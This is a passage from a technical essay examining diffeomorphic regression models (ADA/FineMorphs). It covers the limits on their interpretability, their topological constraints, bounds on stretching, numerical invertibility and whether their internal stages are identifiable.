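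Because the widths decrease, the four stages can be described as moving from broad changes to local corrections. But this description follows from the settings and would apply to any data set. A reader can't learn from it which concrete mixes or wing shapes need a local correction, or why. On Concrete, the four-diffeomorphism model reduced the error from 4.86 to 4.49 and took about three times as long to train. On Yacht, the error rose from 0.72 to 0.78.

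### Splitting a prediction into a line and a correction

The formulas allow an exact reading of any ADA prediction. Let w be the list of readout weights. Because the readout is affine, its value at the end of the flow is

readout(z(1)) = readout(z(0)) + w · (z(1) − z(0)).

The starting position z(0) is an affine function of the inputs, so readout(z(0)) is also affine in the inputs. Every prediction is therefore a linear formula plus a correction. The correction depends on how far the flow moves the point in the direction of the readout weights, and movement at right angles to them doesn't change the prediction. In the example x1 + x2², the linear part is x1 and the correction is x2², which equal 1 and 4 at (1, 2).

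For the Concrete model, an analyst could write out the linear part, with one coefficient per ingredient and one for age, and report the correction for each sample in megapascals. This would show which samples the flow changes most. The linear part may not be the best linear regression for the data, because training fits it together with the flow.

The correction can be divided further. At each of the ten steps, each of the 927 training points adds

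(1/10) × K(z(t), z_l(t)) × (w · a_l(t)).

The correction is the sum of these 9,270 terms. Grouping them by training point would show which old samples raised or lowered the new prediction, and an engineer could look up those samples. But it is hard to predict the effect of a change from the terms. If the engineer adds cement, the new sample starts in a different place, takes a different path and passes the training points at different distances, so all the kernel values change. Merry and colleagues consider a sum of 10,000 contributions uninformative, and a sum of 9,270 terms is close to that unless the analyst can find meaningful groups among them.

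### What the parts and the plots show

Lohr and Younes fix the kernel width of the baseline at 0.5 and rely on the first affine stage to stretch or shrink the data to suit it. The length of each column in that stage's matrix is the distance a data point moves when one standardised input increases by 1. If the column for an ingredient has length 0.1, the kernel between two samples that differ only by one standard deviation in that ingredient is 0.996, so the flow moves them almost identically. If the column has length 3, the kernel is 0.09 and the flow can move the two samples almost independently. An analyst can therefore use the column lengths to see which inputs let the flow move similar samples differently.

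The same matrix also mixes the inputs. The third internal coordinate of the Concrete model is a weighted sum of all eight inputs and the dummy dimension, not the third ingredient alone. A designer who wanted each coordinate to keep the name of its input could restrict the first stage to rescaling each input separately. Lohr and Younes mention a version without a first affine stage, but set it aside because the user would have to choose a kernel width for each data set.

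The velocity field assigns a nine-dimensional vector to every point at every time step. A plot can show a slice of the field, such as the vectors when two coordinates vary and the other seven stay fixed. The analyst has to choose the seven fixed values, and different values may give a different picture.

Trajectory plots show the data at successive times in the flow. Lohr and Younes plot the training points for Kin8nm, Concrete and Energy at times 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and colour each point by its true answer. The colours show whether points with similar answers have gathered and whether the answers increase steadily in some direction, as the readout requires.

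However, the plots show only three principal components, the three perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. The Concrete data has nine internal coordinates, so the plots leave out six dimensions. Two points that seem to meet may be far apart in one of the omitted dimensions. Four snapshots of a projection therefore can't demonstrate smooth invertibility, although Lohr and Younes say they do. The evidence for invertibility comes from the mathematics of the flow and from running it backward.

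Principal components may also leave out the direction that matters for the prediction, because it need not be among those with the greatest variation. Younes avoided this problem in his ring example by using the direction that separates the classes as one axis and choosing the other two from what remained. A regression plot could likewise use the direction of the readout weights as one axis. A point's position along that axis would then be the linear part of the prediction at time 0 and the full prediction at time 1, and the movement between the two would be the correction.

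Another plot shows where the map expands or contracts space by displaying the determinant of the Jacobian, the factor by which the map changes small areas or volumes. A determinant of 2 means that a small region doubles in size, and a change of sign from one place to another means that the map folds. In *Residual Networks as Geodesic Flows of Diffeomorphisms*, Rousseau and Fablet (2018) adapted this plot from medical imaging. They trained four residual networks to classify points on spirals in the plane. All four were more than 99% accurate, but the determinant ranged from −5.59 to 6.34 in the ordinary network, which therefore folded the plane, and from 0.30 to 1.44 in the most constrained one.

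The Jacobian determinant does not always show the deformation that a regression's predictions depend on. The map (x1 + x2², x2) slides points sideways without changing area, so its determinant is 1 everywhere and a plot of the determinant would be a single colour.

### How many numbers define the deformation

Younes gives the size of the transformation as the number of time steps times the number of dimensions times the number of training points. For the Concrete model, that is

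10 × 9 × 927 = 83,430 numbers.

The two affine stages add only 100 numbers. Running the flow also requires the 927 training samples, because the arrows start from their positions. A linear regression on the same data has nine numbers. The three-layer dense network that beat ADA on Concrete has 43,521, about half as many as the diffeomorphism.

The count exaggerates how freely the model can vary. The deformation cost keeps the arrows of neighbouring points from varying independently. Lohr and Younes also derive optimality conditions which imply that, in continuous time, the arrows of an optimal flow at time 0 determine all the later ones. In principle, 9 × 927 = 8,343 numbers would then be enough to specify the flow. That is still far too many to read, so understanding the deformation requires summaries and plots.

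The Year model's first affine stage reduces 90 inputs to ten coordinates, so it isn't invertible, and the inputs can change in at least 80 independent directions without affecting the prediction. This makes the model easier to read in one respect, because the prediction depends on a song only through ten weighted sums, and an analyst can list the weights.

None of these readings comes with a test of its usefulness. Lohr and Younes argue for accuracy, controlled smoothness and robustness when the training data has gaps. They don't test explainability, interpret any fitted matrix or say what a deformation reveals about concrete.

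### Why anatomy is easier to read

In shape analysis, the deformed space is physical space. A point in a brain scan has three coordinates in millimetres, and the distance between two points is a distance in the head. If the determinant is 1.2 around a cavity in the brain, the map enlarges that region by about 20%. A radiologist can interpret this and compare it with the scans.

Younes warns that his method differs from shape analysis, even when the data are images. He applied it to handwritten digits of 14 × 14 pixels. Shape analysis would deform the two-dimensional page and so bend the digit's strokes. In his classifier, each image is a single point with 196 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel, and the diffeomorphism moves that point. The resulting image could have bent strokes, different brightness values, or the same pixels in a scrambled order.

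Tabular data is even further from physical space. Suppose the standard deviation of cement content is 100 kilograms per cubic metre and that of age is 60 days. After standardisation, 100 kilograms of cement count as the same distance as 60 days. This equivalence depends on the spread of the sample, not the chemistry of concrete, and a new sample would change it. The first affine stage then changes the distances again to improve the fit. The flow does expand a region of this space, but an engineer has no independent idea of what the volume of a region of ingredients and ages should be.

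The choice of kernel adds to the difficulty. The baseline kernel depends only on distance, so it treats every direction alike, including directions that combine cement with age. That is reasonable in physical space, because rotating a patient's head doesn't change its anatomy. Younes points out that such a kernel may be a poor choice for structured data, and proposes kernels in which the velocity of each coordinate depends only on neighboring coordinates in a given network. In a regression, this restriction could encode which inputs belong together, and it would give a reader fewer interactions to examine.

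### Later diffeomorphic models

Chukwuemeka and Mang cite FineMorphs as the extension of diffeomorphic learning to regression. Their own work covers classification and density estimation, and mainly improves how the models are trained. In a test with three rings of points, their best methods reached a reference level of the objective in 17 to 21 iterations, while the fastest conventional method took 58. If the improvement carries over to regression, it would take less computation to train a model several times and compare its stages.

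In *Diffeomorphism-based feature learning using Poincaré inequalities on augmented input space*, Verdière, Prieur and Zahm (2025) build a regression to replace a slow scientific simulation with a fast approximation. They construct a diffeomorphism from coupling layers, keep only its first few coordinates as features, and fit a second function from those features to the simulation's output. They train the diffeomorphism using the simulation's gradients, so that the output varies as little as possible when the discarded coordinates change. In one test, they had 100 training points from a function of 20 inputs that depended only on the distance from the origin. Training the diffeomorphism first and then fitting the second function was more accurate there than training both together.

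If one or two features are enough, this design lets a reader see the whole second function in a single plot. But Verdière and colleagues note a trivial solution, in which the only feature is the answer itself and the second function returns it unchanged. The plot would then be a straight line, and all the difficulty would lie in explaining the feature, as it does with the readout of FineMorphs.

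## Checking what invertibility and smoothness guarantee

Some properties of a smooth invertible model follow from its construction and hold whatever the data. Others depend on whether the model has a dummy dimension, how much it deforms the space, and the numerical precision of the computation.

### What the readout discards

Suppose the last stage maps a data point to z, a list of d internal coordinates. The readout returns a · z + b, where a is the list of readout weights and b is a constant. Moving z at right angles to a doesn't change the prediction, and there are d − 1 independent directions at right angles to a. The internal positions with the same prediction therefore form a flat sheet with d − 1 dimensions, such as a line in the plane or a plane in three-dimensional space.

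Running the stages backward bends this sheet into a level set. In the running example, x1 + x2², the inverse takes each point (5, v) on the line u = 5 to (5 − v², v), on the parabola of inputs whose prediction is 5. Invertibility gives the analyst a formula for all inputs with a given prediction, which an ordinary network doesn't provide.

### Why the model has no peaks or troughs

Without dummy dimensions, the prediction is a · φ(x) + b, where φ is all the stages combined and a is the vector of readout weights. The gradient, which lists the slope in each input, is the transposed Jacobian of φ multiplied by a. The Jacobian of a diffeomorphism always has an inverse, because going forward through φ and then back changes nothing. Its transpose is therefore invertible too, and an invertible matrix sends only the zero vector to zero. So the gradient is never zero unless every readout weight is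 zero.

The model can't have a peak or trough inside the input region, because every slope would be zero there. From any input, some small change raises the prediction and the opposite change lowers it, so the highest prediction over a region lies on its edge. If a crop grows best with moderate amounts of both water and fertiliser, the model's best recommendation would still be at the edge of the tested range.

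The prediction can still be U-shaped in one input if it has a nonzero slope in another input at the bottom of the U. In the running example, the gradient is (1, 2·x2). With x1 fixed, the prediction has a minimum at x2 = 0, where its slope in x1 is still 1.

With only one input, a smooth invertible model must always rise or always fall, because, as Younes notes, a diffeomorphism of the line is monotone. Suppose such a model is used to predict y = x² for x between −1 and 1. If the model always rises, its predictions cannot all be off by less than 1/2, because they would have to be above 1/2 at −1 and below 1/2 at 0. A model that always falls has the same problem between 0 and 1. The largest error is therefore at least 1/2, which is no better than predicting 1/2 everywhere.

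The model does better on average error, but its shape is misleading. For x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the rising function that fits x² with the smallest mean squared error is flat at 1/4 until x = 1/2 and then follows x². A smooth invertible model can approximate this function closely and account for about 37% of the variance, but someone reading the fitted curve would conclude that x hardly matters below 1/2.

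Kuehn and Kuntz (2024), in *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs*, prove both results for any number of inputs. If the true answer is the squared distance from some point, a model whose gradient is never zero has an error of at least r²/2 somewhere within distance r of that point. Their proof that the gradient is never zero also holds with an affine stage before the flow, as long as that stage doesn't increase the number of coordinates and its matrix has full rank, as almost all matrices do. The proof therefore covers the Year model of Lohr and Younes. That model adds a dummy dimension, but its first stage then reduces the 90 inputs to ten coordinates, so its predictions can't have a peak or trough either.

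A model can have a low training error and still be subject to this limit. In two or more dimensions, a diffeomorphism can move any finite set of distinct points to any other positions, as long as those are also distinct. Suppose the answers are low in the middle of the data and high all around the middle. The model can match every training answer if its region of low predictions extends outward through a gap between training points. The region has to extend outward somewhere, because the inputs with predictions below a given value form a bent half-space, which always reaches infinity. It may cross an unmeasured part of the input space, where the model's predictions would be far too low.

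### What one dummy dimension changes

To fit y = x² exactly, replace x by (x, 0) and apply the map

(x, z) → (x, z + x²).

The dummy coordinate changes from 0 to x², and a readout with weights 0 and 1 returns that value. The inverse is (x, w) → (x, w − x²). The gradient in the two coordinates is (2x, 1), which is still never zero. But at x = 0 it points entirely along the dummy dimension, where real inputs can't vary. The slope in x alone is zero at that point, so the model can have a trough there.

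The same construction works for any number of inputs and any smooth function f:

(x, z) → (x, z + f(x)).

Younes uses it to show how much his classifiers can represent. Kuehn and Kuntz prove that a flow with one extra dimension can represent any continuously differentiable function exactly if its designer can choose the velocity field freely. The velocity fields in Lohr and Younes's model fade to zero far from the data, so the model can approximate x² only over a bounded range.

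If f is a trained neural network with smooth activation functions, the complete model makes the same predictions as the network. Wrapping the network reveals nothing new about it, so an argument for explainability needs something more, such as a small deformation or a form simple enough to describe.

The penalty on deformation discourages this kind of wrapping. Younes expects training to usually produce a map that also moves the original coordinates, because moving points only along the dummy dimension rarely gives the lowest penalty. A dummy dimension can also make the deformation smaller. In one of his examples, a circle of points from one class lies inside a half-ellipse of points from the other. A diffeomorphism of the plane can separate them, but the one he fitted with a dummy dimension was closer to the identity map.

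The extra dimension makes level sets harder to find. Running the stages backward from the flat sheet produces positions with different dummy values, but only those where the value is zero correspond to real inputs. For f = x1² + x2² and a prediction of 5, the sheet bends into a bowl, and the real inputs form the circle where the bowl crosses z = 0.

### Rings and linked shapes

Lohr and Younes use Rings, a data set with two inputs, to illustrate the need for an extra dimension. After they add one dummy dimension, their baseline model moves the points so that an affine function can represent the answers.

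*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* explains why such shapes cause trouble. The linking number counts how many times one shape winds around another. It is 1 or −1 for a disc surrounded by a ring in the plane, and for two interlocking rings in three dimensions. The paper proves that a flat boundary can separate two linked shapes only after they are unlinked. A diffeomorphism of the space can't unlink them, because it preserves the linking number up to sign.

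The classification result also limits regression. Suppose the true answer is 0 on one of the interlocking rings and 1 on the other. If every prediction were off by less than 1/2, the flat sheet of internal positions where the prediction is 1/2 would separate the rings, which is impossible. A model without dummy dimensions must therefore be off by at least 1/2 somewhere on the rings.

The accompanying experiments tested how well networks could classify points from two interlocking rings. Ordinary networks with three units per layer and ReLU activations, which face the same obstruction, never classified more than 92.8% of held-out points correctly. Residual networks of the same width reached 100% in their best runs. They can unlink the rings because their layers can fold space, which a flow can't do. Adding one dimension removes the obstruction without folding.

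It is less clear how often real data have this problem. The same work includes a search for links between classes of photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. For 27 of the 45 pairs of classes, the search found links in at least 70% of eleven runs. But the search used only three principal components of images with 3,072 pixel values, and shapes that are linked in a projection need not be linked in the original space.

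Results from Lohr and Younes suggest that extra dimensions make little difference on their benchmarks. They tested neural differential equations with and without five dummy dimensions. Adding them reduced the error from 1.16 to 0.93 on Yacht and from 3.96 to 3.85 on Power. The error stayed at 0.71 on Wine and rose slightly on Concrete, from 5.21 to 5.25. A model with no peaks or troughs can evidently predict many real data sets about as well as one that allows them.

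### How far a stage can stretch distances

The deformation cost limits how far a stage can pull neighbouring points apart or push them together. The limit follows from the energy of the motion in three steps:

1. The kernel determines a constant C such that the velocities at two places differ by at most C × √energy × the distance between the places.
2. The distance between two moving points therefore grows or shrinks at a relative rate of at most C × √energy.
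3. Over one unit of time, the logarithm of the distance changes by at most C × the average of √energy, which is at most C × √(average energy). For the cheapest motion, the average energy is the deformation cost.

A stage therefore multiplies any distance by a factor between

exp(−C × √cost) and exp(C × √cost).

The same limits apply to the inverse, because reversing the velocities doesn't change the energy.

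For small distances, the baseline kernel of Lohr and Younes is approximately 1 − 0.4 × distance². Doubling 0.4 and taking the square root gives C = √0.8, or about 0.89. When two points one unit apart move in opposite directions at speed 1, the energy is 6.55, so the distance between them can grow at a relative rate of at most 0.89 × √6.55, or about 2.29. The actual rate is 2, so the limit is fairly tight in this case.

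Suppose a stage has a deformation cost of 0.61. The exponent is then about 0.7, and the largest factor is exp(0.7), or 2.0, so two points one unit apart end up between 0.5 and 2.0 units apart. With four such stages, the exponents add up to 2.8 and the largest factor is 16.4. The same two points could then end up between 0.06 and 16.4 units apart.

Dividing a given total deformation cost among more stages weakens the guarantee. The four stages have a total cost of about 2.45. A single stage with the same cost would have an exponent of only 1.4 and a largest factor of 4.1. Narrower kernels also weaken the guarantee, because C is inversely proportional to the kernel width. In the four-diffeomorphism model that Lohr and Younes tried on Airfoil, C rises from 0.56 for the widest kernel to 2.24 for the narrowest. Comparing total deformation costs can therefore be misleading if the models have different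 numbers of stages or different kernels.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) list similar limits for several types of invertible layer. They warn that multiplying the limits of many layers usually overstates the true stretching. The four stages together reach the factor of 16.4 only if each one stretches the same pair of points as much as it can.

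These limits also make the no-peak result more precise. In the coordinates where the flow starts, the gradient's length is at least the length of *a* divided by the largest factor, so the model needs a large deformation to come close to a peak. If *a* has length 1 and the largest factor is 2.0, the prediction's slope in its steepest direction is always at least 0.5.

The determinant of the Jacobian doesn't measure this stretching. It is 1 everywhere in the running example, yet at (1, 2) the map stretches short distances by a factor of 4.24 in one direction and shrinks them to 0.24 of their length in another. These largest and smallest factors are the Jacobian's singular values, so an analyst who wants to know how much a stage distorts distances should calculate them.

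### How far a slope can be trusted

Because the model is differentiable, its slopes predict the effect of small changes. The error grows with the square of the change. If M is the largest size of the second derivative along the way, the error for a change of size h is at most

M × h² / 2.

In the running example, the second derivative in x2 is 2 everywhere, so the error is exactly h². At (1, 2), the slope in x2 is 4:

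| Change in x2 | Change predicted from the slope | True change |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.41 |
| +1 | +4 | +5 |
| +4 | +16 | +32 |
| −4 | −16 | 0 |

The last row changes x2 from 2 to −2, which leaves its square the same. At (1, 0), raising x2 by one adds 1 to the prediction, but the slope in x2 is zero there, so a reader might wrongly conclude from the slope that x2 has no effect.

A limit on stretching doesn't tell the analyst how far a slope remains valid. The map

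(x1, x2) → (x1 + 0.01 × sin(100 × x2), x2)

never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 1.62. With the same readout as before, the slope in x2 at x2 = 0 is 1. But if x2 rises by 0.031, the sine completes half a wave and the prediction is back where it started. The slope is accurate only for changes much smaller than that.

With the baseline kernel, the deformation cost limits second derivatives as well as slopes, so it heavily penalizes such rapid waves. But these calculated limits may be too loose to be useful, so the analyst still has to compare predicted changes with actual ones.

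### When Euler steps can be undone

The guarantees so far apply to a continuous flow, but a computer approximates the flow with N Euler steps, each of which moves a point from y to y + v(y)/N. Two different points can land in the same place only if the difference between their velocities is N times the distance between them. The step is therefore invertible if the velocities at any two points differ by less than N times the distance between them.

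In the baseline model, with ten steps and C = √0.8, a step cannot fold space if the energy at that step is below 125. An analyst can calculate the energy from the fitted arrows. At higher energies, this argument no longer rules out folding, but the step doesn't necessarily fold space.

Approximating an invertible flow with Euler steps can make it non-invertible. For example, with a velocity of −10y, the continuous flow shrinks every distance to about 0.00005 of its length, but this is reversible. With ten Euler steps, the first step sends every point to y − y = 0, so the points' original positions cannot be recovered.

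Even if every step is invertible, following the velocities backward with Euler steps doesn't exactly undo the forward steps. For example, if the velocity at position y is y and the starting position is 1, ten forward steps each multiply the position by 1.1 and end at 2.594. Ten backward steps each multiply it by 0.9 and end at 0.904. The recovered input is almost 10% too low, although the map hasn't folded. With 40 steps in each direction, it is still 2.5% too low.

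To undo an Euler step exactly, the computer has to find the old position that leads to the new one. It can guess the old position, calculate the movement from there, subtract that movement from the new position and repeat with the result as the next guess. For a new position of 1.1, the first guess is 1.1, and the next ones are 0.99, 1.001 and 0.9999. In this example, each round reduces the error by a factor of ten. Anyone who uses a model's inverse should check whether the software applies this method.

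### Inverses that fail on a computer

A computer also rounds its numbers, and an inverse that stretches distances enlarges the rounding errors. Behrmann and colleagues demonstrate this with a coupling layer that multiplies a coordinate by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Each layer makes the difference between two values of that coordinate ten times smaller, so after nine layers, values that started as 1 and 2 differ by a billionth. Single-precision numbers have only about seven significant digits, so both values are stored as the same number and the inverse can't recover them, even though its formula is correct.

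Another experiment by Behrmann and colleagues shows why regression is especially vulnerable. They trained Glow, a normalising flow made of coupling layers, to predict two numbers from two inputs. One of the outputs hardly varied, so the network learned to squash the plane almost onto a line. Its inverse then sent some points far outside the original data. Prediction error alone doesn't penalise such severe squashing, but a normalising-flow objective does, and adding one with a weight of only 0.00000001 made the inverse stable.

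Accuracy gives no warning of the problem. Behrmann and colleagues trained several invertible networks to classify CIFAR-10 images:

| Coupling layers | Stabilising penalty | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift only | none | 89.73% | 0.043 |
| Scale and shift | none | 89.07% | infinite |
| Scale and shift | on stretching in both directions | 89.47% | 0.00096 |
| Scale and shift | normalising-flow objective | 89.71% | 0.0013 |

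The unstable network was almost as accurate as the others, but it shrank distances in some directions to about two trillionths of their original length. Layers that only shift their inputs are safer because, if the shift changes gradually, the same limit on stretching applies to all inputs. For layers that also scale by a variable amount, the limit depends on how large the inputs are.

A model's inverse may also work on data like its training data and fail on other data. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but its reconstruction error was infinite for 39% of photographs from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, and for all images of random noise. A residual flow, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, never produced an infinite error, although it reconstructed CIFAR-10 images less precisely than Glow.

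Rounding is still a problem in more recent work. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes networks that repeat an invertible step until the result settles. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits of the small one, so the networks use 64-bit numbers for additions and subtractions and 32-bit or less for everything else. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes how the regression objective could make a generative model that should be exactly invertible lose this property on a computer. The remedy was to add noise to the training data, gradually reduce the noise to zero, and run the finished model in 64-bit arithmetic.

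*FloDR* (2026), a method for drawing two-dimensional maps of complicated data, has a more reliable inverse. On four data sets, the typical relative error after a round trip was between 0.0000003 and 0.0000006 in single precision. But a position on the map fixes only two of the internal coordinates, and the inverse exaggerates the others if their values don't occur in the training data. To find an input for a chosen position, the method therefore starts from the average of the 15 nearest training points and adjusts it step by step. A successful round trip shows that the inverse works for the internal coordinates of real data, but doesn't show whether it works for other combinations of coordinates.

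The penalty on deformation helps limit how much diffeomorphic regression enlarges errors. Even if four stages enlarge them by a factor of 16.4, single-precision rounding remains harmless. The affine stages lack this protection, and the ridge penalty can make their inverses large by keeping their weights small. If the first affine stage shrinks some direction to a thousandth of its length, its inverse enlarges errors in that direction a thousandfold. An analyst should therefore check the smallest singular value of that stage's matrix and run a round trip on both typical and unusual inputs.

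### Predictions in a gap in the data

One might expect smoothness to help where training data are missing. Lohr and Younes tested this with gap splits, which earlier researchers had created. For each input, they sorted the examples by that input, trained on the lowest and highest thirds, and tested on the middle third. A data set with six inputs therefore has six splits. The table shows average test errors. For the dense networks, it gives the best of five, chosen by test error.

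| Data set | ADA, ordinary splits | ADA, gap splits | Linear, gap splits | Dense network, gap splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 4.86 | 7.61 | 10.75 | 7.28 |
| Energy | 0.50 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Kin8nm | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Naval | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Power | 3.39 | 5.33 | 4.47 | 4.33 |
| Protein | 3.24 | 5.13 | 5.34 | 5.08 |
| Wine | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Yacht | 0.72 | 1.02 | 9.24 | 2.33 |

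Yacht is the best case for ADA. Its error rises only from 0.72 to 1.02, while linear regression has an error of 9.24. On Power, however, ADA has a higher error than linear regression (5.33 compared with 4.47), although ADA was clearly better on the ordinary splits. Lohr and Younes acknowledge this result, which puts ADA 22nd of 25 methods. Their model with four diffeomorphisms reduces the error to 4.67, still slightly worse than the linear model.

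On Energy, the error is seven times as large as on the ordinary splits, and most of the advantage over linear regression disappears. The error also varies widely between splits, and its average has a standard error of 1.20. The Power average comes from only four splits, so it is uncertain too. The results support Lohr and Younes's claim that the model rarely fails badly, but they don't show that smoothness makes predictions in a gap reliable.

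The stretching limits help explain why. Suppose the first affine stage leaves distances unchanged, the readout weights have length 1 and the flow stretches distances by at most 2.0. The prediction for an input half a unit from the nearest training point can still differ from the prediction at that training point by up to one standard deviation of the answer. Smoothness rules out sudden jumps, but it allows many different curves where there is no training data.

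The model behaves more predictably very far from the data. The kernel fades with distance, so the velocities there are close to zero and the flow hardly moves a point. The correction disappears, leaving only the linear part of the prediction. That part may be a poor guide on its own, so an analyst can compare the prediction with an ordinary linear regression on the same data before relying on it.

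## Checking whether the internal stages are unique

An accurate description of what each stage does in a fitted model may still reveal little about the data, because another training run might give the same predictions through different stages. A part of a model is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it uniquely, up to stated symmetries such as a change of sign. A smooth invertible model can predict accurately even if its stages are not identifiable.

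Suppose a model applies stage φ1 and then stage φ2. Choose any smooth invertible map h, add it to the end of the first stage and add its inverse to the start of the second:

new first stage: x → h(φ1(x))

new second stage: y → φ2(h⁻¹(y)).

The inverse cancels h, so every prediction stays the same. Both new stages are still smooth and invertible. But a data point now has the coordinates h(φ1(x)) instead of φ1(x) between the two stages, and the predictions don't constrain h.

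The last stage isn't unique either, although h must then leave the readout's value unchanged. In the running example, x1 + x2², a single stage takes (1, 2) to (5, 2) and the readout returns the first coordinate. If the stage also applies (u, v) → (u, v + u), the point ends at (5, 7) and the readout still returns 5. The predictions fix only the coordinate that the readout uses, which in this example is the prediction itself. Maps that give the same predictions can still give different counterfactuals. The Linearizer, a design with a linear map between two invertible networks, has a similar freedom, because any invertible matrix can be moved from one part to the next.

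### Two chains for one function

One chain for the running example adds x2² to the first coordinate in a single stage. At (1, 2), that coordinate goes from 1 to 5. A second chain first subtracts 3x2² and then adds 4x2². At the same point, the coordinate goes from 1 to 1 − 12 = −11, and then to −11 + 16 = 5. Both chains give the same output for every input. The second chain's first stage is the first chain's stage followed by the map h(u, v) = (u − 4v², v), and its second stage is the inverse of h.

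An analyst who read only the first stage of the second chain would wrongly report that x2² lowers the result. In general, the first stage can add c·x2² and the second (1 − c)·x2² for any number c. A plot of the data between the stages could therefore show a curve that bends in either direction, with any degree of sharpness.

### What the deformation cost rules out

Training minimises more than the prediction error, and the penalty on deformation makes the detour through −11 expensive. Suppose that each stage moves every point at constant velocity, and let E be the energy of the motion that adds x2² over the region containing the data. Multiplying all velocities by c multiplies the energy by c². If both stages use the same kernel, the costs are:

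| First stage adds | Second stage adds | First coordinate at (1, 2) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2² | nothing | 1 → 5 → 5 | E |
| −3x2² | 4x2² | 1 → −11 → 5 | 9E + 16E = 25E |
| ½x2² | ½x2² | 1 → 3 → 5 | ¼E + ¼E = ½E |

The penalty rules out the misleading chain, but the chain with the lowest penalty of the three divides x2² equally among its stages. It would be correct to say that the first stage of this model captures half of the effect, but the number of stages determines that share, not the data. With four stages, each would add a quarter of x2².

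The split also depends on the kernels. If the penalty for the same motion is three times as large in the second stage as in the first, the total penalty is c²E + 3(1 − c)²E. This is smallest at c = 3/4, so the first stage produces three quarters of the motion.

### Shifts and rotations that cost nothing

Some changes to the stages leave the whole training objective unchanged, including the penalties. Lohr and Younes use one of them in their proof that a best model exists, though the proof doesn't establish that there is only one. They show that the constants of every affine stage except the last can be set to zero if the velocity fields shift along with the data and the last constant compensates. The predictions stay the same. The deformation cost also stays the same, because it doesn't depend on where in the internal space the motion takes place. The ridge penalty doesn't change either,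 because it applies only to the matrices.

For instance, a first affine stage could add 3 to the second coordinate of the running example, sending (1, 2) to (1, 5). The flow would then subtract 3 before squaring, so it would add (5 − 3)² = 4, and the prediction would again be 5. The sign of an internal coordinate and a sample's distance from the origin therefore have no meaning.

Rotations are free as well, because the baseline kernel depends only on distance. Let R be any rotation or reflection of the internal space of an ADA model, and change the model in three steps:

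1. Apply R to the output of the first affine stage. All starting positions turn together, so the distances between them and the kernel values stay the same.
2. Apply R to every arrow. Each velocity is a sum of arrows multiplied by kernel values, so the velocities turn too. Every Euler step ends at the turned version of its old end point.
3. Apply R to the list of readout weights w. The readout computes (Rw) · (Rz), which equals w · z because turning two lists together doesn't change their dot product.

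The rotated model makes the same predictions as the original, so its errors are the same. The energy is also the same because it depends only on kernel values and dot products of arrows. Rotating the columns of the first matrix and the readout weights preserves their lengths, so the ridge penalty doesn't change either. The two models therefore have exactly the same training objective value.

A rotation of 45 degrees changes the running example as follows:

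| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the flow | (1, 2) | (−0.71, 2.12) |
| Movement | (4, 0) | (2.83, 2.83) |
| End of the flow | (5, 2) | (2.12, 4.95) |
| Readout weights | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Prediction | 5 | 5 |

In the original, one coordinate gives the answer and the other keeps x2. In the rotated version, both coordinates mix x1 with x2 and both contribute to the answer. The Concrete model has nine internal coordinates, so its rotations have 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 free angles. Nine free shifts bring the total to 45 free parameters, so each solution belongs to a 45-parameter family whose members all have the same objective value. Giving the third internal coordinate of such a model a name such as "curing" would be unjustified, because another member of the family would have a different third coordinate.

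Several of the ways to interpret an ADA model still work despite these symmetries. Rotating or shifting the internal space doesn't change the linear part of a prediction or the correction that the flow adds to it. The column lengths of the first matrix, the distance each sample moves and the singular values of the flow's Jacobian also stay the same. Plots of principal components can only be mirrored, as long as no two components have equal variance.

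A designer can remove most of the rotations by allowing the first affine stage only to rescale each input, because a rotation would usually mix the inputs. Each internal coordinate would then start as one rescaled input and could keep that input's name, although the flow could still mix the coordinates afterwards.

### Settings and starting values

A quantity that rotation leaves unchanged may still depend on choices made before training. Suppose a designer doubles the kernel width from the default of 0.5. The predictions can stay the same if all internal distances and arrows double and the readout weights halve. This rescaling quadruples the deformation penalty and the ridge penalty on the first matrix, and cuts the readout's penalty to a quarter. The old solution is then usually no longer optimal, so training should end with a different division between the linear part and the correction.

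The scaling of the inputs has a similar effect, because it depends on the training sample. If the standard deviation of the concrete's age were twice as large in a new sample, the model would have to double the age column of its first matrix to treat a given number of days as before, which would quadruple that column's ridge penalty. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem, because its coefficients adjust to the new units without any penalty.

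The order of the kernel widths can even reverse the description of the stages. On Airfoil, Lohr and Younes tried both orders for chains of different lengths:

| Diffeomorphisms | Error, widths decreasing | Error, widths increasing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

Chains with decreasing widths did better each time, but the longest chain with increasing widths was still more accurate than the best dense network. That chain's stages would move from local changes to broad ones, the reverse of the usual description.

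The random starting matrices and the small random numbers in the dummy dimension may also affect which way the data bend. For y = x², one run might lift the points to x², while another might find the mirror-image solution, lowering them to −x² and giving the readout a negative weight. Runs can also stop at solutions that are not related by any symmetry, since the objective may have several local minima.

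### What identifiability theory adds

Statisticians have long studied a related problem in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover hidden, statistically independent sources from measurements that mix them, such as individual voices from recordings of several people talking at once. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that if the mixing is linear and noiseless, and there are as many measurements as sources, non-Gaussian sources are identifiable up to their order, scale, sign and a shift. The result does not extend to Gaussian sources, because rotating Gaussian sources of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the data cannot determine the original axes.

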